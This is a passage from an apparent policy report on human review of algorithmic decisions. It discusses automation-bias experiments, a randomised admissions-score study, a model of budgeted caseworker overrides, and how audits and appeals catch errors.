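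The professionals followed the software's advice in 55% of cases, according to a conference abstract about the experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, so these results do not mean that they obeyed it blindly. If the advice always favoured one applicant in a pair, tossing a coin would have matched it in 50% of cases. The generic model was also more accurate in the researchers' own checks, at about 91% compared with 85%, so ignoring it for the sake of fairness could have cost participants money. People in a University of Washington hiring experiment seem to have been more compliant, because HRD's *Is your AI hiring system making you racist?* reports that they "mirrored" the bias of the AI that advised them.

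*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better. A more accurate system gives its reviewer fewer mistakes to find and override, so we would expect this pattern.

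The right comparison depends on whether the law lets an agency's software decide alone. If it does, the agency should ask whether its reviewers improve the decisions. If a person must decide, the question is whether AI helps that person, and the relevant finding is that AI helped people on average. A benefits office cannot answer either question from an average over tasks as different as spotting fake reviews and diagnosing disease.

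### Two scores for the same applicant

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on real decisions by admissions officers at a highly selective American university. The university had stopped requiring standardised test results during the pandemic and was receiving more applications, so it gave officers a score from 1 to 10 to help them decide which files to read first. The researchers built two models that used earlier decisions to predict whether the university would admit an applicant. They used the same method and kinds of information for both, but trained one on a single year of applications and the other on two.

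The models were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores to 73% of applicants. For each of 19,545 applications in the 2021–22 cycle, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the officers would see. This tested whether an applicant's chances depended on an arbitrary choice between two defensible models. Officers saw only one score and did not know which model had produced it, so the experiment did not test whether warning them about the uncertainty would help.

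The design also avoids the ethical problem of knowingly giving real applicants bad scores to see whether officers notice, because neither model was clearly worse. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that displaying the less favourable score still had consequences for some applicants.

They call the effect they measured "algorithmic sensitivity". It is the share of applicants who would get in if everyone's higher score were displayed, minus the share who would get in if everyone's lower score were displayed. Random assignment let the researchers estimate this difference, as it did in the Dane County bail trial. Among the 14,305 applicants whose scores differed, the university admitted about 4.4% of those with the higher score on display and 4.0% of those with the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.21).

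Larger gaps between the two scores did not consistently have larger effects, although they would have if officers had anchored on the number. The experiment rules out an average effect of much more than one percentage point. But when only 4% of applicants get in, one point would raise an applicant's chance by a quarter, so the experiment could have missed an effect that mattered to applicants.

The result could mean that officers gave the score little weight, or that they took it seriously but knew that a 6 and a 7 may mean much the same, and the experiment doesn't show which. Applicants with higher scores were admitted more often, but this would have happened even if no officer had looked at the score, because the models had learned to predict the officers' own choices. If officers ignore the score, an arbitrary number can't mislead them, but they also lose the benefit of a good one.

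The experienced officers in the experiment did not simply follow the software. They had recommendation letters and school counsellors' reports that the models lacked, and the university never used the score to accept or reject anyone automatically. Lee and colleagues think these conditions may have helped, but they did not vary them, so they can't say which mattered. The experiment also does not show that the officers' decisions were right, because there is no agreed correct answer about whom a university should admit.

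Other field studies they review also found that professionals changed the effect scores had in practice. Judges in Virginia gave longer sentences to defendants with higher risk scores, but were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores, and used the scores less over time. The tool did not bring the public safety gains its designers expected. An ethnographic study of a police department and a criminal court found that algorithmic tools tended to move discretion to less visible parts of the organisation, much as Crozier's theory suggests.

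### A limited number of overrides

Admissions officers could override the score as often as they liked, but other reviewers can do so only a limited number of times, because housing places run out or managers question anyone who does it too often. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) works out how a caseworker should use a fixed number of overrides within a fixed period.

In the model, two households arrive in each period and only one place is available. The official policy gives it to the needier household, but the other may benefit more. The caseworker can override the policy if she has any overrides left. She should do so only when the gain is at least as large as the gain she can expect from saving the override for later. If V(t, k) is the total welfare she can expect with t periods and k overrides remaining, the smallest gain that justifies an override is V(t − 1,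 k) − V(t − 1, k − 1).

For example, a caseworker might have one override left and two weeks in which to use it. In half of all weeks the policy is right and an override gains nothing. In a quarter of weeks an override would gain 2 units of welfare, and in another quarter it would gain 10. If she saves the override for the second week, she can expect a gain of 3 (0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 10). So in the first week she should use it for a gain of 10 but not for a gain of 2. With three weeks left, the gain needed to justify using it immediately rises from 3 to 4.75, because she has two later chances to find a better case.

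Multiplying every gain by 100 also multiplies the threshold by 100, so the caseworker's decisions stay the same. Pokharel and colleagues prove that this holds for a broad family of distributions. How often she should override depends on how the gains are distributed, not on their size. If most gains are similar, waiting achieves little and she should use her overrides early. If 45% of weeks offer a gain of 1 and 5% offer a gain of 100, the first-week threshold is 5.45, so she should wait for a gain of 100, even though an override would do some good in half of all weeks.

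A low override rate is also hard to interpret because the reviewer may be saving her exceptions for an emergency. Limiting exceptions has a drawback too, since the caseworker may have to treat like cases differently to achieve the greatest expected benefit, and defenders of rules want to avoid that inconsistency. In the first example, a household that would gain 2 gets nothing in the first week, but an identical household gets the place in the second week if the override is still unused.

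The model assumes that the caseworker knows exactly how much each household would gain. She therefore never overrides by mistake, which would mean p = 1 in the arithmetic at the start of this section. A caseworker who often misjudges the gain could do harm even if she timed her overrides perfectly.

Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records of homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers there placed households in either emergency shelter or transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more stability. The caseworkers had no fixed number of exceptions and no algorithm to override, so the researchers trained a small decision tree on 34 facts about each household to predict where caseworkers usually placed similar households. They counted each placement that differed from the prediction as an override.

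Caseworkers' overrides varied with the places available. The odds that a caseworker would send a household to a shelter despite a prediction of transitional housing were 19% lower when four or five more households than usual (one standard deviation) had left transitional housing in the previous week, and 16% higher when about six more than usual had left shelters. The model predicts this because a free place makes an exception easier to make. The simpler idea that caseworkers use whatever is available predicts it too, and Pokharel and colleagues accept that their data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

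The odds of an override were also 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and overrides were more common in October, when the federal financial year begins, than in most later months. Caseworkers might have been spending a budget early, or they might equally have met more unusual cases on Mondays, after households had waited through the weekend. Calling these decisions overrides is also questionable, because the tree summarises the caseworkers' own habits. A departure from it may mean that a caseworker made an exception, or only that she followed her usual practice on a fact the tree did not use.

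### The evidence on particular arrangements

Regulators often require human review, but Mosene, Burmeister and colleagues (2025) point out that little is known empirically about how such decisions work in real conditions. The gaps are especially clear when an agency has to choose a particular arrangement for review.

Reviewers can be asked to make their own judgement before or after they see the software's. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) describe two simulated experiments in which participants judged defendants accused of various crimes. Participants received support from what they believed was an AI system, either before or after making their own judgement. Incorrect support made them less accurate, particularly when they saw it before making their own judgement.

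Judging a case before seeing the algorithm's score protects reviewers from being misled by a bad score, but it may also stop them from learning from a good one. The two Colorado child-protection studies used different orders, but neither tested whether the order affected the results. An agency could settle this for its own work by assigning the order at random, which would disrupt little because both groups would still see the score.

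The case is stronger for giving reviewers information that the system lacks. Sele and Chugunova's participants had no such information and made the results worse. Lee and colleagues cite a randomised trial at Georgia State University, where advisers used an algorithm to help decide which students to support. The trial's researchers estimated that the advisers had plausibly used information outside the algorithm to target about two-thirds of their interventions. Allegheny's hotline workers also corrected many wrong scores by using records that the software had failed to read.

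Extra information alone is not enough, because most of the mid-Atlantic bail judges gave weight to the wrong facts. An agency also has to find out which additional facts are worth acting on. It could record the fact behind each override and later check how often overrides based on that fact were right. If overrides based on a missing telephone number were right 30% of the time and those based on a warning from a pretrial officer 70%, the agency could tell reviewers to stop overriding because of a missing telephone number, assuming that both kinds of error matter equally.

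Except in extreme cases such as Cigna's, the evidence on time per case comes mostly from laboratory studies. Lee and colleagues note that people in these studies anchor on the displayed score when under time pressure. Neither the admissions experiment nor the Colorado trial varied how long reviewers had. More time also doesn't help if the reviewer has nothing more to look at. Sele and Chugunova's participants could not have learned why a pupil had done unusually well from the nine facts they were given, however long they had.

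Adding eight minutes of review to each of 10,000 cases also takes more than 1,300 hours. An agency might do better to have reviewers take about an hour on each of 1,300 cases, phoning the claimant and checking the answer. But it would have to choose the right cases, and the software's uncertainty estimates are a poor guide to errors caused by facts it never received.

If reviewers had to give a written reason for agreeing with the software as well as for disagreeing, agreeing would no longer be the easier option. The closest evidence is *Accountability and automation bias* (Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, 2000), in which students doing a simulated flight task made fewer automation bias errors when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Having to write a reason is different from being held accountable for accuracy,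 though, and an official with hundreds of files might paste the same sentence into each.

Who reads the reasons also matters. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study put their company's interests first, so a reviewer who writes for her manager may simply argue better for whatever the manager wants. Asking for reasons in only a random tenth of cases would limit the paperwork, and sending them to someone outside the chain of command would reduce the pressure to please the manager. No experiment described here has tested this arrangement.

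Random audits are the only way to measure p, and the auditor should sample overrides separately from accepted outputs. In the example of 10,000 decisions, reviewers with p = 0.6 leave 520 errors among the 9,200 outputs they accept, and those with p = 0.4 leave 680. A sample of 200 accepted outputs would therefore contain about 11 errors in the first case and 15 in the second, which is too close to tell good reviewers from bad ones. A sample of 200 overrides would show a clearer difference, with about 120 correct changes in the first case and 80 in the second. The auditor still needs the sample of accepted outputs to find errors that reviewers missed.

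Measuring performance does not by itself improve it. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Sele and Chugunova gave their participants no feedback, and reviewers in real offices often never learn that they were wrong either. An audit could supply that feedback, but it is not yet known whether this would make reviewers better. Where people disagree about the right answer, as in university admissions, auditors can't calculate p, but they can still display one of two equally good scores at random and check whether decisions follow it.

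An appeal adds a second reviewer and lets the applicant point out what the first one missed. There is little experimental evidence about appeals, but the studies of advice suggest that the second reviewer may defer to the first. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's participants followed a human expert as readily as an algorithm, and Sele and Chugunova's participants made smaller corrections to the largest errors, whether those errors came from a person or a model. Having the second reviewer decide from the file before reading the first decision might prevent such deference, but the evidence for this comes from simulations with AI advice.

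Appeals also can't correct mistakes that nobody contests. Suppose half of the 840 errors left by the better reviewers in the example are wrongful refusals. If 18% of those applicants appeal, which is the appeal rate for nursing-facility refusals in Medicare Advantage, even a perfect appeal reviewer will correct only about 76 of the 840 errors.
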